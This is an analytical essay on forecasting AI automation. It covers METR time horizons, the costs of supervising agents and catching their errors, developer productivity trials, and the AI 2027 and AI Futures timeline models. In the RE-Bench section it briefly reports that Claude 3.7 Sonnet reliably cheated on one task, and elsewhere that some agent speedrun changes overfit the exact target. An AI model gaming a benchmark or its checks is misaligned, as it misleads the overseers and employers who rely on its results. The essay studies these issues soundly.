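The reply is weaker for the recent trend, which is the one many forecasters extend. In the figures Lee lists, the horizon went from 40 minutes for o1 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in 14 months. That is 4.2 doublings, or one every 3.4 months. If one of those doublings were spurious, the true doubling time would be 4.4 months. Kwa passes on a similar warning from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, that METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025 because human timings are so sparse for the longer tasks.

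Contamination could also affect the growth rate if later models have memorised more of the public solutions than earlier ones. Even a growth rate that is right for METR's tasks may be wrong for messier work.

METR found that horizons also grew exponentially in other fields. Its choice of testers can't explain that growth, because the comparison used benchmarks that other people had built, with human times from several sources. When a reader mentioned this growth in the comments under Witkin's article in Transformer, one reply, apparently Witkin's, said that readers should not change their minds at all in response to METR's results. That goes too far, though nearly all of those benchmarks were tidy, a weakness they share with METR's own tasks.

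## The cost of supervision and of undetected errors

To decide whether to use an agent, an employer needs to know how much its mistakes cost and how easy they are to spot, as well as its success rate on the employer's own messy tasks. An agent that fails most of the time can still save money if its mistakes are cheap and easy to spot. But if one missed mistake costs as much as a hundred finished tasks are worth, even an agent that fails only once in fifty attempts can lose money.

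### The break-even success rate

Let *H* be the cost of having a person do a task. An agent's attempt costs *a* to run, and instructing the agent and checking its output takes *s* worth of somebody's time. The agent succeeds with probability *p*. If it fails, the checker notices with probability *d*, and a person then does the task over for *H*. A failure that nobody notices costs *L*. Delegating pays when

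$$a + s + (1-p)\,\bigl(dH + (1-d)L\bigr) < H$$

Solving for *p* gives the required success rate:

$$p > 1 - \frac{H - a - s}{dH + (1-d)L}$$

The top of the fraction is what the employer saves when the agent succeeds, and the bottom is the average cost of a failure.

Suppose a task costs $400 to do by hand and $20 for an agent to attempt, and checking the agent's work costs $80 and catches 90% of failures. If a missed failure does $400 of damage, because somebody has to redraw a chart for an internal memo, the agent must succeed 25% of the time to break even with doing the task by hand. If a missed failure does $40,000 of damage, because a payment system charges customers twice, the agent must succeed 93% of the time, or 99% if nobody checks its work. With checking, an agent that succeeds half the time would save an average of $100 on each chart and lose an average of $1,880 on each change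 to the payment system.

These differences can move a forecast by years. With METR's log-logistic curve and a doubling time of 4.3 months, an agent that has just reached a 50% success rate on a task passed 25% about eight months ago, and will reach 93% in about 19 months and 99% in about 33. The dates span almost three and a half years, although the task, the agent and the trend are the same. A forecaster who applies one required success rate to all work will therefore predict dates that are too late for some tasks and too early for others.

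Checking is itself worth paying for only if it costs less than the damage it prevents:

$$s < (1-p)\,d\,(L-H)$$

For the chart, *L* equals *H*, so checking prevents no damage, and skipping it would lower the required rate from 25% to 5%. For the payment system, an $80 check that catches 90% of failures is worthwhile unless the agent succeeds more than 99.8% of the time. If automatic tests that cost $10 per task and caught 99.5% of failures were used instead, the required rate for the payment system would fall to 38%, and the agent that succeeds half the time would save $71 per task.

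The formula leaves out the cost of people's own mistakes. If people make a $40,000 mistake on 1% of tasks, a task done by hand costs $800 on average. The required rate then falls from 93% to 85% with the $80 check, and from 99% to 98% without a check.

### Fewer interventions, harder repairs

Thomas Kwa's figure of 98% or more, in METR's note on the limits of time horizons, applies to tasks where failures are serious and the output is hard to check. If an $80 check catches only half of all failures, the rate required by the formula also reaches 98% once a missed failure costs about $30,000.

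Kwa also warns that doubling the time horizon doesn't double the degree of automation. Even if an agent needs half as many human interventions, the failures that remain will probably be more complex and take longer to fix. Suppose a developer steps in 20 times during a project, for 10 minutes each time. If a better agent needs help only 10 times but each problem takes 20 minutes to fix, the developer still spends 200 minutes on supervision.

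The break-even formula leaves this out because it sets the cost of repairing a failure equal to the cost of doing the task by hand. A repair could cost more if somebody first has to work out what the agent did. If each repair cost $600 instead of $400, the required rate for the memo chart would be 48% instead of 25%.

To turn a time horizon into a speed-up, Kwa wants to know how long people spend prompting the AI, waiting for it, checking its output and writing code by hand. Researchers would have to measure this for tasks of various lengths and AIs with various time horizons, using data such as coding-tool logs or screen recordings.

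An employer would also need *d* and *L*, which are harder to measure because people don't log errors they haven't noticed. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) proposes that independent auditors check finished work done with and without AI, not knowing which is which. Dividing the time saved per task by the extra errors per task then gives the longest an error can take to put right before the AI stops being worthwhile. If an AI saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks, it is worthwhile only if an error takes less than 600 minutes to put right.

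Lijo applies this to an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave consultants a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% got the right answer. Those with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes, but only 60% were right. The AI was worth using only if a wrong answer took less than 47 minutes to put right, about nine minutes longer than the task took without AI. A wrong answer that reaches a client would usually cost far more than 47 minutes of a consultant's time.

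### The ceiling on the speed-up

Supervision also limits how much faster work can get, however good the agent is. If instructing the agent and checking its work take a fifth as long as doing the task by hand, the speed-up can't exceed a factor of five.

Lijo calculates this ceiling for GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks. An expert takes an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review an attempt at it, while GPT-5 produces a draft in about four and a half. OpenAI's announcement described frontier models as roughly 100 times faster than experts, but that figure counts only the model's working time. If an expert reviews every draft, the work can be at most 3.6 times as fast, even if every draft is perfect. Graders preferred GPT-5's draft to the expert's own work 39% of the time. If the expert redoes the rest of the tasks from scratch, the work is only 1.12 times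 as fast.

The ceiling rises with better agents only if supervision takes a smaller share of the work on longer tasks. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) argues that for work with many new decisions, this share won't shrink as tasks get longer, because people must still specify what they want, and the time this takes grows in proportion to the task. Automatic checking reduces the share but can't bring it to zero, since knowing that an output is wrong isn't enough to know what the right one is. For routine work that a program can check, the paper predicts that human effort will stay about constant as tasks get longer. If this is right, a longer time horizon is worth much more in routine programming than in research or product strategy.

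### How often people miss an agent's errors

The 90% detection rate in the examples looks optimistic for errors that aren't obvious. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. On two of the tasks, the agent's code had a "silent" defect, meaning that the code passed the automatic checks but violated a requirement or failed on an unusual input. Participants were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality, and they could read the code and run their own tests.

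Participants caught and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable data, or 39%. For 79% of the defects they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Beginners resolved 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on average on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, though some of the extra time presumably went into fixing the code.

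With an $80 check that catches 39% of failures, the required success rate for the payment system is 98.8%, only slightly below the 99% required without checking. Most workplaces would probably catch more than 39%. That figure covers only errors that got past automatic checks, and participants easily spotted errors that made a check fail. The participants also had no stake in the code, and only seven of them were advanced programmers.

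Specialists missed errors in other kinds of work too. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewing an AI's ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of the planted errors and disputed 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 29% of the smallest errors and 55% of the largest. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), researchers re-examined 30 agent runs that human annotators had marked as successful and judged eight to be failures. Such mistakes also affect success rates on any benchmark that relies on human judges.

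How long should somebody spend checking? Lijo answers with a model from search theory, in which the chance of finding an error within *V* minutes is

$$1 - e^{-V/\kappa}$$

and κ is the average time needed to find an error that is there. Take κ = 5 minutes, a repair time of 10 minutes, and 600 minutes of damage from a missed error. The best policy is then to check until the chance that the draft contains an error that the checker has missed falls to 0.85%. That takes about 20 minutes if half of all drafts are wrong and 9 minutes if 5% are.

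In this model, checking is worthwhile until the AI's error rate falls below 0.85%. Until then, a better AI reduces the time spent checking but doesn't make the finished work more accurate. Each tenfold cut in the error rate saves about 11.5 minutes of checking, so raising an AI's success rate from 90% to 99% saves more time than raising it from 50% to 90%, although the latter looks much bigger on a benchmark.

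People can use this policy only if they know the error rate. A checker who thinks the rate is a tenth of its true value saves about 12 minutes of working time per task but loses 33.5 minutes overall once the extra missed errors are counted. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.85%, someone would have to check 352 drafts and find them all correct.

A worker may also have less reason than the employer to check for errors. If a missed error costs the worker $400 and the employer $40,000, the worker gains nothing by checking and would delegate to an agent with a 5% success rate. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) study this conflict in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, using nearly the same cost equation. They find that small differences in how well people detect errors can shift them from checking carefully to not checking, even if everyone acts rationally. AI can then make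 someone who is poor at detecting errors less valuable to the employer while making that person's work easier.

Software teams already show signs of strain from reviewing AI-written code. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) cites data from more than 10,000 developers showing that review time per pull request rose by 91% in teams that used AI heavily. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that people go through 11.8% more rounds of discussion when reviewing AI-written code than human-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) summarises research showing that many AI-written pull requests get no review.

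*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that companies will come under growing pressure to use unchecked AI output, because the cost of automating a task is falling much faster than the cost of having a person verify the result. If so, adoption could run ahead of a forecast based on the required success rate, and the missed errors could turn up later as losses.

### METR's developer trials

METR (2026) has run two randomised trials that timed developers with and without AI, including the time they spent instructing the AI and checking its output. In the earlier trial, from February to June 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers worked through 246 issues from their own projects and could use AI only on randomly selected issues. They took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), but believed it had made them about 20% faster.

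The tools of early 2025 are long obsolete, and the slowdown is in the past. But the size of the misjudgment still matters, because many current claims about productivity rely on what users report.

Lijo reanalysed the data and found that AI increased the total time spent on all issues by 24%. METR's 19% describes the effect on a typical issue, because METR averaged the logarithms of completion times. With a more cautious method for such a small group of developers, the interval around the 19% just includes zero. No developer did the same issue both with and without AI, so the data are compatible with AI having helped on anywhere between 3% and 82% of the issues. After code review, developers spent 14.9 minutes per issue on corrections when they had used AI and 9.7 minutes when they had not, but this difference could be due to chance.

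METR began the second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who completed more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). METR considers both figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved.

The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. Another finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people choosier. Developers who ran several agents at once, or did something else while an agent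 worked, had trouble saying how long a task had taken.

A reanalysis found signs of this selection among the tasks that developers did submit. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimated a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save a lot of time. Tasks that developers held back for the same reason might have shown an even larger gain. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models speed developers up meaningfully, but that this kind of trial can no longer measure by how much.

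An alternative is to start from how much people produce. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) converts this into a gain in research output with a standard economic formula. If *M* is the increase in code and β the share of working time that researchers used to spend on coding, then total output rises by a factor of

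$$U = M^{\beta}$$

With β at one half, eight times as much code means about 2.8 times as much research.

Kwa then assumes that AI helps less with high-stakes code, where people have more reason to check. In one version, AI speeds up low-stakes code 23-fold and high-stakes code 2.8-fold, and research output rises by a factor of 2.5. If AI also uses 1.83 times as many lines for the same result, the plausible range is 1.8 to 2.1. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, and other METR staff disagree with the analysis. Its weakness for an employer is that counting lines of merged code doesn't measure how well anyone checked them or what the missed errors will cost.

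### What agent runs cost

Running an agent costs little on many tasks. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark of answering questions about code and writing tests, reports about $0.35 per task for Gemini 3 Flash, which passes 15% of the time, and $1.90 for GPT-5.4, which passes 40%. Each success therefore costs about $2.33 with Gemini 3 Flash and $4.75 with GPT-5.4, and both amounts are trivial compared with a developer's wage. The $20 in the examples is high for work of this kind.

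Costs rise steeply near the limit of what a model can do. Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* uses a 2025 METR chart to compare agents' cost per hour of human work with that of a human engineer at $120 an hour. The agents' lowest hourly costs ranged from $0.40 for Grok 4 to $40 for OpenAI's o3. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. Its total cost per task therefore rose about 24 times, from about $10 to $240, for a task less than three times as long. On the two-hour task, the agent costs as much as the engineer before anyone has checked its work, and it fails about half the time.

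Ord warns that METR only estimated the prices of OpenAI's models and that the true costs may be several times lower. The models are also old. But if the newest agents are always expensive on the longest tasks they can do, METR's trend gives the date when an agent can first do a task, and agents will only later do it more cheaply than a person.

Retries make long tasks even more expensive. Suppose an agent with a 16-hour horizon and a constant hazard rate retries each task until a free and perfect checker accepts the result. Each attempt costs $10 for every hour the task would take a person, and the person costs $150 an hour. On a 32-hour task, the agent needs four attempts on average and costs $1,280, compared with $4,800 for the person. On a 64-hour task, it needs 16 attempts on average and costs $10,240, compared with $9,600 for the person. Making attempts ten times cheaper would raise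 the break-even task length from 63 hours to 116, and doubling the horizon instead would raise it slightly more.

The cost of a single task is hard to predict. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times each on every problem in SWE-bench Verified. For the same model and problem, the most expensive run typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest. Experts' estimates of how long a person would need were only weakly related to how many tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, the agents used. About 7% of the problems rated at under 15 minutes took more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour. Agents also tended to use more tokens on problems that every model failed than on those that every model solved, apparently because they don't detect when they should stop.

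### The expenditure horizon

In July, METR (2026) proposed a measure based on cost, called the expenditure horizon. It is the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement on a problem. The agent gives better value only below that budget, because METR assumes that agents find the easy improvements quickly and then slow down sooner than people.

METR tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. Contributors had cut the time from 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR interviewed two of them and had an AI estimate the work behind each record. From this, it estimated that a further 1% speed-up would take about 16 hours of human work, or $2,500. It then had six models start from a record set in March 2026, with up to $10,000 each for computing and model use.

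GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had expenditure horizons of $0, because their apparent gains proved to be noise when METR repeated the measurements. The other four models had horizons of $600 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 had the longest, at $3,300, with a final speed-up of about 1.5%. GPT-5.5 had a horizon of $2,300 and a speed-up of about 1%. METR estimates that all the human work on the contest cost roughly $250,000, so it sees little effect so far from agents working alone.

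Counting only usable work and including the cost of checking it would shrink these horizons further. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes that account for about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and rejected the rest, in some cases because the changes were too closely fitted to the exact target. At a cost of $3,300, the agent had achieved as much as $3,300 of human work would. If the same share of that improvement were accepted, the project would have got about $2,000 worth of usable work. The agents' costs also leave out the time that METR and the maintainer spent checking their results.

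The results depend heavily on the cost of human work. If a 1% speed-up costs $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon is $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon is $14,400. METR's set-up was also inefficient, as experiments used 70–90% of most budgets. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* points out that METR didn't test newer models such as Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, or people working with AI, which is how most AI-assisted research happens.

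### AI reviewers, tests and calibration

All these calculations could change quickly if AI takes over the checking. An AI reviewer costs far less than a person and can check material that people skip. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists assessed AI-written reviews of papers from Nature-family journals, and several were impressed that the AI had read the code behind a paper. One said a human reviewer would not have opened the code.

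Shen and colleagues tested how many errors AI reviewers catch in 90 changes that AI agents had written for Django, a widely used web framework. All 90 had passed a benchmark's tests, but 55 were wrong by stricter standards. Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed each change at three levels of effort, and could run the code and write their own tests. The best combination, Opus 5.5 at high effort, caught 30 of the 55 and wrongly rejected 2 of the 35 correct changes, at $0.12 per review. The cheapest, Haiku 5.5 at low effort, caught 12 and cost $0.002 per review.

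This table applies the break-even formula to the $400 task for several kinds of checking. The detection rates for silent defects and for the AI reviewer come from the experiments by Dissanayake and colleagues and by Shen and colleagues. The other rates are the constructed ones used above.

| Checking | Cost | Failures caught | Required rate, $400 damage | $4,000 damage | $40,000 damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
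| None | $0 | 0% | 5.0% | 90.5% | 99.1% |
| Person, silent defects | $80 | 39% | 25.0% | 88.4% | 98.8% |
| AI reviewer | $0.12 | 55% | 5.0% | 81.2% | 97.9% |
| Person, careful check | $80 | 90% | 25.0% | 60.5% | 93.1% |
| Excellent automatic tests | $10 | 99.5% | 7.5% | 11.5% | 38.1% |

The AI reviewer is cheap enough to be worth using for almost any serious error, and with it an agent can fail about twice as often and still be useful. But where a mistake costs $40,000, the reviewer is far from enough to make an agent with a 50% success rate useful. Running the same reviewer again might not help much. When Shen and colleagues repeated 20 of Opus 5.5's reviews, the model reached the same verdict every time.

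The true detection rate may be higher than 55%. For 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the stricter test may demand something that the original request never asked for, so accepting the change could have been right. (Shen works on a product that uses AI reviewers and has no obvious reason to understate how good they are.)

Agents can also check their own work. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) studied ten agents on a benchmark of command-line tasks. They almost always checked their answers, and on average they detected 61% of the wrong ones and repaired about half of those. That removes roughly 30% of failures without taking any human time. If the agents also reported the errors they had found but couldn't repair, a person would know about 44% of the remaining failures without looking for them.

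AI reviewers, like people, check too little when they trust the work too much. Lijo had Claude Sonnet 5.5 review short financial briefs, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. When the instructions gave the true error rate, the reviewer checked every figure and no error got through. When they gave a rate of 3%, it usually checked nothing, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with an error. Adding a warning to treat the stated rate as unverified barely helped. The reviewer corrected the figure every time it looked up a line that exposed the error, so in this task it missed errors only because it didn't check.

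Unnecessary review also costs money. In another part of the experiment, Lijo compared having Sonnet write the briefs alone with having a cheaper model write them and Sonnet review them. Neither approach let an error through, but the one with review cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long.

Better calibration could help people choose which outputs to check. Suppose an agent succeeds 80% of the time and flags a quarter of its outputs as doubtful, including three quarters of its failures. Its discrimination score would be 0.81, about equal to the best score among the four most successful agents that Rabanser and colleagues tested on GAIA. If people check only the flagged outputs of the $400 task, the average cost of checking falls from $80 to $20, but the share of failures caught falls from 90% to 68%. This is cheaper than checking everything as long as a missed failure costs less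 than about $1,700.

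## How forecasters build these constraints into their models

Forecasters who extrapolate benchmark scores usually know that the scores leave things out, and they correct for this in several ways. They raise the required success rate, require a time horizon much longer than the job, add months for abilities that the benchmark doesn't test, or add a lag for adoption. Some define the event they are forecasting as AI doing the work in practice. The published forecast is often just a year, so readers can't tell which corrections it includes.

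The forecast behind AI 2027 is easier to examine because it gives a number for almost every step. AI 2027 is a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) uses two methods to predict when the scenario will reach its first big milestone, the "superhuman coder". This is an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do. The company must also be able to use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many copies as it has research engineers, each working 30 times as fast as its best engineer.

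### A ten-year horizon

The first method, time-horizon extension, extends METR's trend until it reaches a required length. It starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% time horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025. It uses a doubling time of 4.5 months, a compromise between the long-run trend of seven months and the faster pace of more recent models.

Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic chose very different required horizons. Lifland thinks an AI could automate large coding projects if it could fairly consistently do real work that takes the best engineers six months. But METR's tasks are tidier than real work, and METR timed competent newcomers instead of the best people in the field. Lifland therefore requires a horizon of 10 years on METR's scale, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years. Jurkovic requires only a month and a half, reasoning that METR's own testers have a 50% horizon of about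 90 minutes and that an AI with a month-long horizon could do much of AI research with a little help from colleagues.

Raising the requirement from six months to ten years multiplies it by 20, which takes 4.3 doublings, or about 19 months. This is all the time Lifland adds to his forecast for the difference between METR's tasks and real work.

The required success rate is 80% throughout. Lifland argues that an AI whose skills were as even as a person's would need a rate slightly below 50%, since METR's task lengths come only from people's successful attempts. The AIs of 2025 were much more uneven, so they might need a rate above 90%. Lifland expects a superhuman coder to be more even than those AIs and chooses 80%, partly because METR publishes time horizons at that success rate.

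The model treats the 80% as certain, because a stricter success rate could always be entered as a longer horizon instead. On METR's log-logistic curve, with the usual slope, an AI with a 10-year horizon at 80% has a horizon of about three months at 99%. Lifland's requirement is therefore stricter than "80%" makes it sound. (With the flatter curve of Claude Opus 4.6, the 99% horizon would be only two and a half weeks.)

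Two small corrections then add 4 months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtract 1.2 months because companies have better models internally than the ones METR can test.

Lengthening the horizon from 15 minutes to 10 working years takes 16.3 doublings. At 4.5 months each, and with the two corrections, the superhuman coder would arrive in July 2031. Lifland's median was August 2027. Most of the difference comes from assuming that AI will speed up AI research and that each doubling of the horizon may be easier than the last. In that second case, going from one month to two would take less progress than going from one hour to two. Lifland gave this "superexponential" growth a 45% chance, exponential growth 45%, and slowing growth 10%.

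If each doubling takes *g* times as long as the one before, and the first takes *d* months, then *n* doublings take

$$d \times \frac{1-g^{\,n}}{1-g}$$

The model sets *g* at 0.9 for superexponential growth and 1.1 for slowing growth. These are the dates for several required horizons, leaving out the two corrections and any help from AI research:

| Required 80% horizon | Doublings | Each takes 10% less time | All take the same time | Each takes 10% more time |
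|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 10.0 | August 2027 | December 2028 | early 2031 |
| 10 years (Lifland) | 16.3 | April 2028 | April 2031 | early 2039 |
| 1,200 years (top of Lifland's interval) | 23.2 | August 2028 | November 2033 | 2055 |

When *g* is 0.9, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months whatever the requirements, so a forecaster can require a very long horizon and hardly change the predicted date. Raising the required horizon from a month and a half to 1,200 years delays that date by only one year.

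In 2025, the pseudonymous critic titotal made the related objection that the starting horizon hardly matters on this curve either. Lifland replied that anyone who enters a much shorter starting horizon should also lower the probability of superexponential growth, because the arguments for it are weaker at short horizons. An update in May 2025 made that probability rise with the horizon instead of fixing it at the start, which moved Lifland's median by 5 months. A correction for diminishing returns in software research moved it by another 13 months, and with some smaller changes the new median was February 2029.

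The reply answers the point about the starting horizon. It is weaker on the required horizon, because the table still applies once the superexponential growth has begun.

### Named gaps after RE-Bench

The second method, benchmarks-and-gaps, lists the missing abilities. It starts from RE-Bench, METR's set of seven machine learning research problems. Lifland and Jurkovic drop two of them, one because a lucky attempt can score well and the other because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated on it. They count the remaining five as saturated at an average score of 1.5, roughly what the best human would reach with eight hours per problem. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 0.6. An S-shaped curve fitted to the record scores reaches 1.5 in 2026.

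Lifland and Jurkovic expected an AI at that level to need substantial supervision on real eight-hour tasks. They then estimated how many months it would take, at the 2024 pace of progress, to get from that AI to a superhuman coder. Each milestone along the way keeps the requirements of the previous one and adds a difficulty. Forecasters from the company FutureSearch made their own estimates. The table gives the medians in months.

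| Gap | What the AI must now handle | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | month-long projects with clear instructions and tests | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Engineering complexity | changing over 20,000 lines in files totalling over 500,000 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Feedback loops | no tests, and only a vague description of the goal | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects | several codebases that depend on each other | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
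| Specialization | the actual projects of an AI company | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 30 times as many agents as engineers, each 30 times as fast | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Other | whatever the list has missed | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum | | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

(The simulation draws each gap from a wide, lopsided distribution, so the median of the total is longer than the sum of the medians.)

The forecasters disagree least about the time horizon. For that gap, and for cost and speed, they had better data than for the rest. They differ by a factor of six on feedback loops, which covers most of what makes work messy. Lifland got there by multiplying guesses. Removing the automatic feedback on RE-Bench might cost 1 to 18 months of progress, this might be 5% to 50% of the way to tasks that are very hard to evaluate, and work on the earlier gaps might already have closed 50% to 90% of the distance.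 OpenAI's o3-mini combined these ranges into 0.8 to 45 months. (Lifland turned "5% to 50% of the way" into a factor of 2 to 10, though 5% would give 20.)

Jurkovic looked at METR's comparison of messier and tidier tasks. On tasks under an hour, AI reached the same success rate on the messier half 15 months later than on the tidier half. On longer tasks the lag was 7 months. A separate estimate from RE-Bench was 12 to 24 months, and Jurkovic expected AI to have covered about half of that by then. The final figure of 3 months is lower than any of these, partly because Jurkovic thinks training on easily scored tasks may carry over to others.

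FutureSearch had a good reason to give a higher estimate. On RE-Bench, agents checked their score 25 to 37 times an hour, while human experts checked 3.4 times. Much of the agents' success came from adjusting settings and checking the score, which is impossible when nobody provides one.

The last step shortens the forecast time to a superhuman coder. As the simulated AI approaches that level, it speeds up research, so progress that would take a month at the 2024 pace takes less than a month. Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder was December 2028, Jurkovic's was 2027 and FutureSearch's was 2032. After the corrections of May 2025, Lifland's was March 2030.

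Lifland trusts this method more than the first because it lists each gap separately instead of combining them all into one long horizon. The two methods add about the same amount of time, though. Lifland's gaps, excluding those for time horizon and for cost and speed, add up to 17.6 months, while lengthening the horizon from six months to ten years added 19 months. The list is still easier to dispute, since a critic can argue that the feedback loops gap should be 18 months instead of 6.

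After titotal's critique, the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, agreed that it might be better to leave out RE-Bench, which was in the model partly because an early version predated METR's work on time horizons. The group also conceded that it should have explained that the forecasters had adjusted the saturation dates by judgment rather than simply reading them off the fitted curve. titotal still thought the model had too many parts, while the group wanted to make a best guess about every factor that matters. The group's view seems better for the gaps, because leaving one out amounts to guessing that it takes zero months.

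Every milestone in the list uses the same 80% success rate. An AI that passed them all could still fail one month-long project in five, and no gap accounts for the time someone would need to identify the failures. No gap accounts for consistency either, and at most part of the feedback gap accounts for robustness to wording.

### The horizon required of an automated coder

In December 2025 the group replaced both methods with a single simulation. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicts the arrival of an "automated coder" that could replace an AI company's entire coding staff. The coder no longer has to work 30 times as fast as the best engineer. METR's 80% horizon must still reach a required length, but its trend now follows "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. If the supply of chips or researchers grows more slowly, so does the horizon.

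The group also used the new model to forecast the old milestone, the superhuman coder. With Lifland's median settings, the forecast moved from January 2027 to December 2031. Two of the five years came from assuming AI would speed up research less, one from counting the computing power that experiments need, one from slower growth in computing power and staff, and one from other settings. Only 0.6 years of the delay related to success rates, and it arose because 80% horizons had grown more slowly than the old model predicted.

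Thomas Kwa examined the model's settings in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). One of them, the "doubling difficulty growth factor", is equivalent to *g* in the formula above. Kwa found that changing this setting alone could move the forecast for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. He suspects that the time horizon is too poorly defined to determine the factor's value precisely.

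The group's case for superexponential growth is that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length, at which point the horizon must be infinite. This argument holds if the horizon means the longest task for which an employer should prefer the AI to a person. But METR's horizon depends only on the AI's own success rate. Lifland and Jurkovic concede in a footnote that an AI could outperform people at every length and still have a finite horizon by METR's definition.

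Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, prefers the superexponential version but also tried the exponential one. The exponential version put the automated coder in 2034, five years later than the superexponential one, or in 2030 with a doubling time of about four months. Kokotajlo was also unsure how long a time horizon the automated coder would need, and asked whether one month at 80% reliability might be enough or whether the horizon would have to be 100 years. On an exponential trend, those horizons are about 10 doublings apart, or more than three years at four months per doubling.

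In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut the required horizon from three years to one and assumed faster doublings. The median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. On an exponential trend with four months per doubling, the shorter requirement would account for about six months of that shift. Part of Kokotajlo's reasoning, as AI Futures Project explains it, is that the AI only has to improve fast enough to keep its horizon ahead of the tasks it meets, so it doesn't have to handle the longest projects at first. Lifland admits to not fully understanding this argument.

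A forecaster can also make a separate forecast for each success rate. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would have a 50% horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas. For a 90% success rate, it predicted only hours or days. With METR's usual slope, an AI with a 50% horizon of one working year would have a 90% horizon of about 155 hours, or nearly a month of work, so Redwood Research evidently expects a much larger drop than that slope implies. Separate forecasts are more useful to an employer than a single date, and they allow horizons at different success rates to grow at different speeds.

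### Anchoring the forecast on time saved

By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had become less confident about the horizon required for an automated coder. It wrote that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to one, or whether any finite horizon does, and it added two other ways to estimate when one will arrive.

The first is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. If *u* is the uplift now, *U* the uplift that an automated coder would give, and *d* the doubling time of *u* − 1, the wait is

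$$d \times \log_2\left(\frac{U-1}{u-1}\right)$$

Kokotajlo's estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of 5 months and a target of 20. With those estimates, the uplift would reach the target in 21 months, in May 2028. But Kokotajlo considers 1.04 a rough lower bound for the current uplift, because it is the smaller of the two speed-ups in METR's second developer trial. Starting from 1.04, reaching the target would take 44 months, until spring 2030.

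Uplift reflects constraints that benchmarks leave out. If an engineer spends the morning writing instructions and the afternoon repairing the agent's work, the uplift is lower. The measure includes most of the time spent on supervision, as well as the time lost to inconsistent runs and misread instructions, but it leaves out errors that nobody has noticed yet.

The speed-up from AI is hard to measure. The doubling time relies heavily on two surveys, seven months apart, in which Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at a factor of 1.25 and then 4. The surveys didn't cover the same people, because the first selected heavy users of the company's coding agent. Kokotajlo argues that the staff probably overestimate their speed-up, but that its growth rate is still informative unless the overestimate has also been growing. Even so, METR's first trial is a reason to be careful, because developers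 in it believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

The second addition combines a trend in revenue with the forecaster's guess at how much a company with an automated coder would earn. The leading AI company's annual revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Customers presumably take some account of AI's failures and the need to check its work before they pay, so revenue reflects many of the missing constraints. But revenue also depends on prices, profit margins and how much computing power a company sets aside for customers, and it doesn't indicate which constraint is limiting AI.

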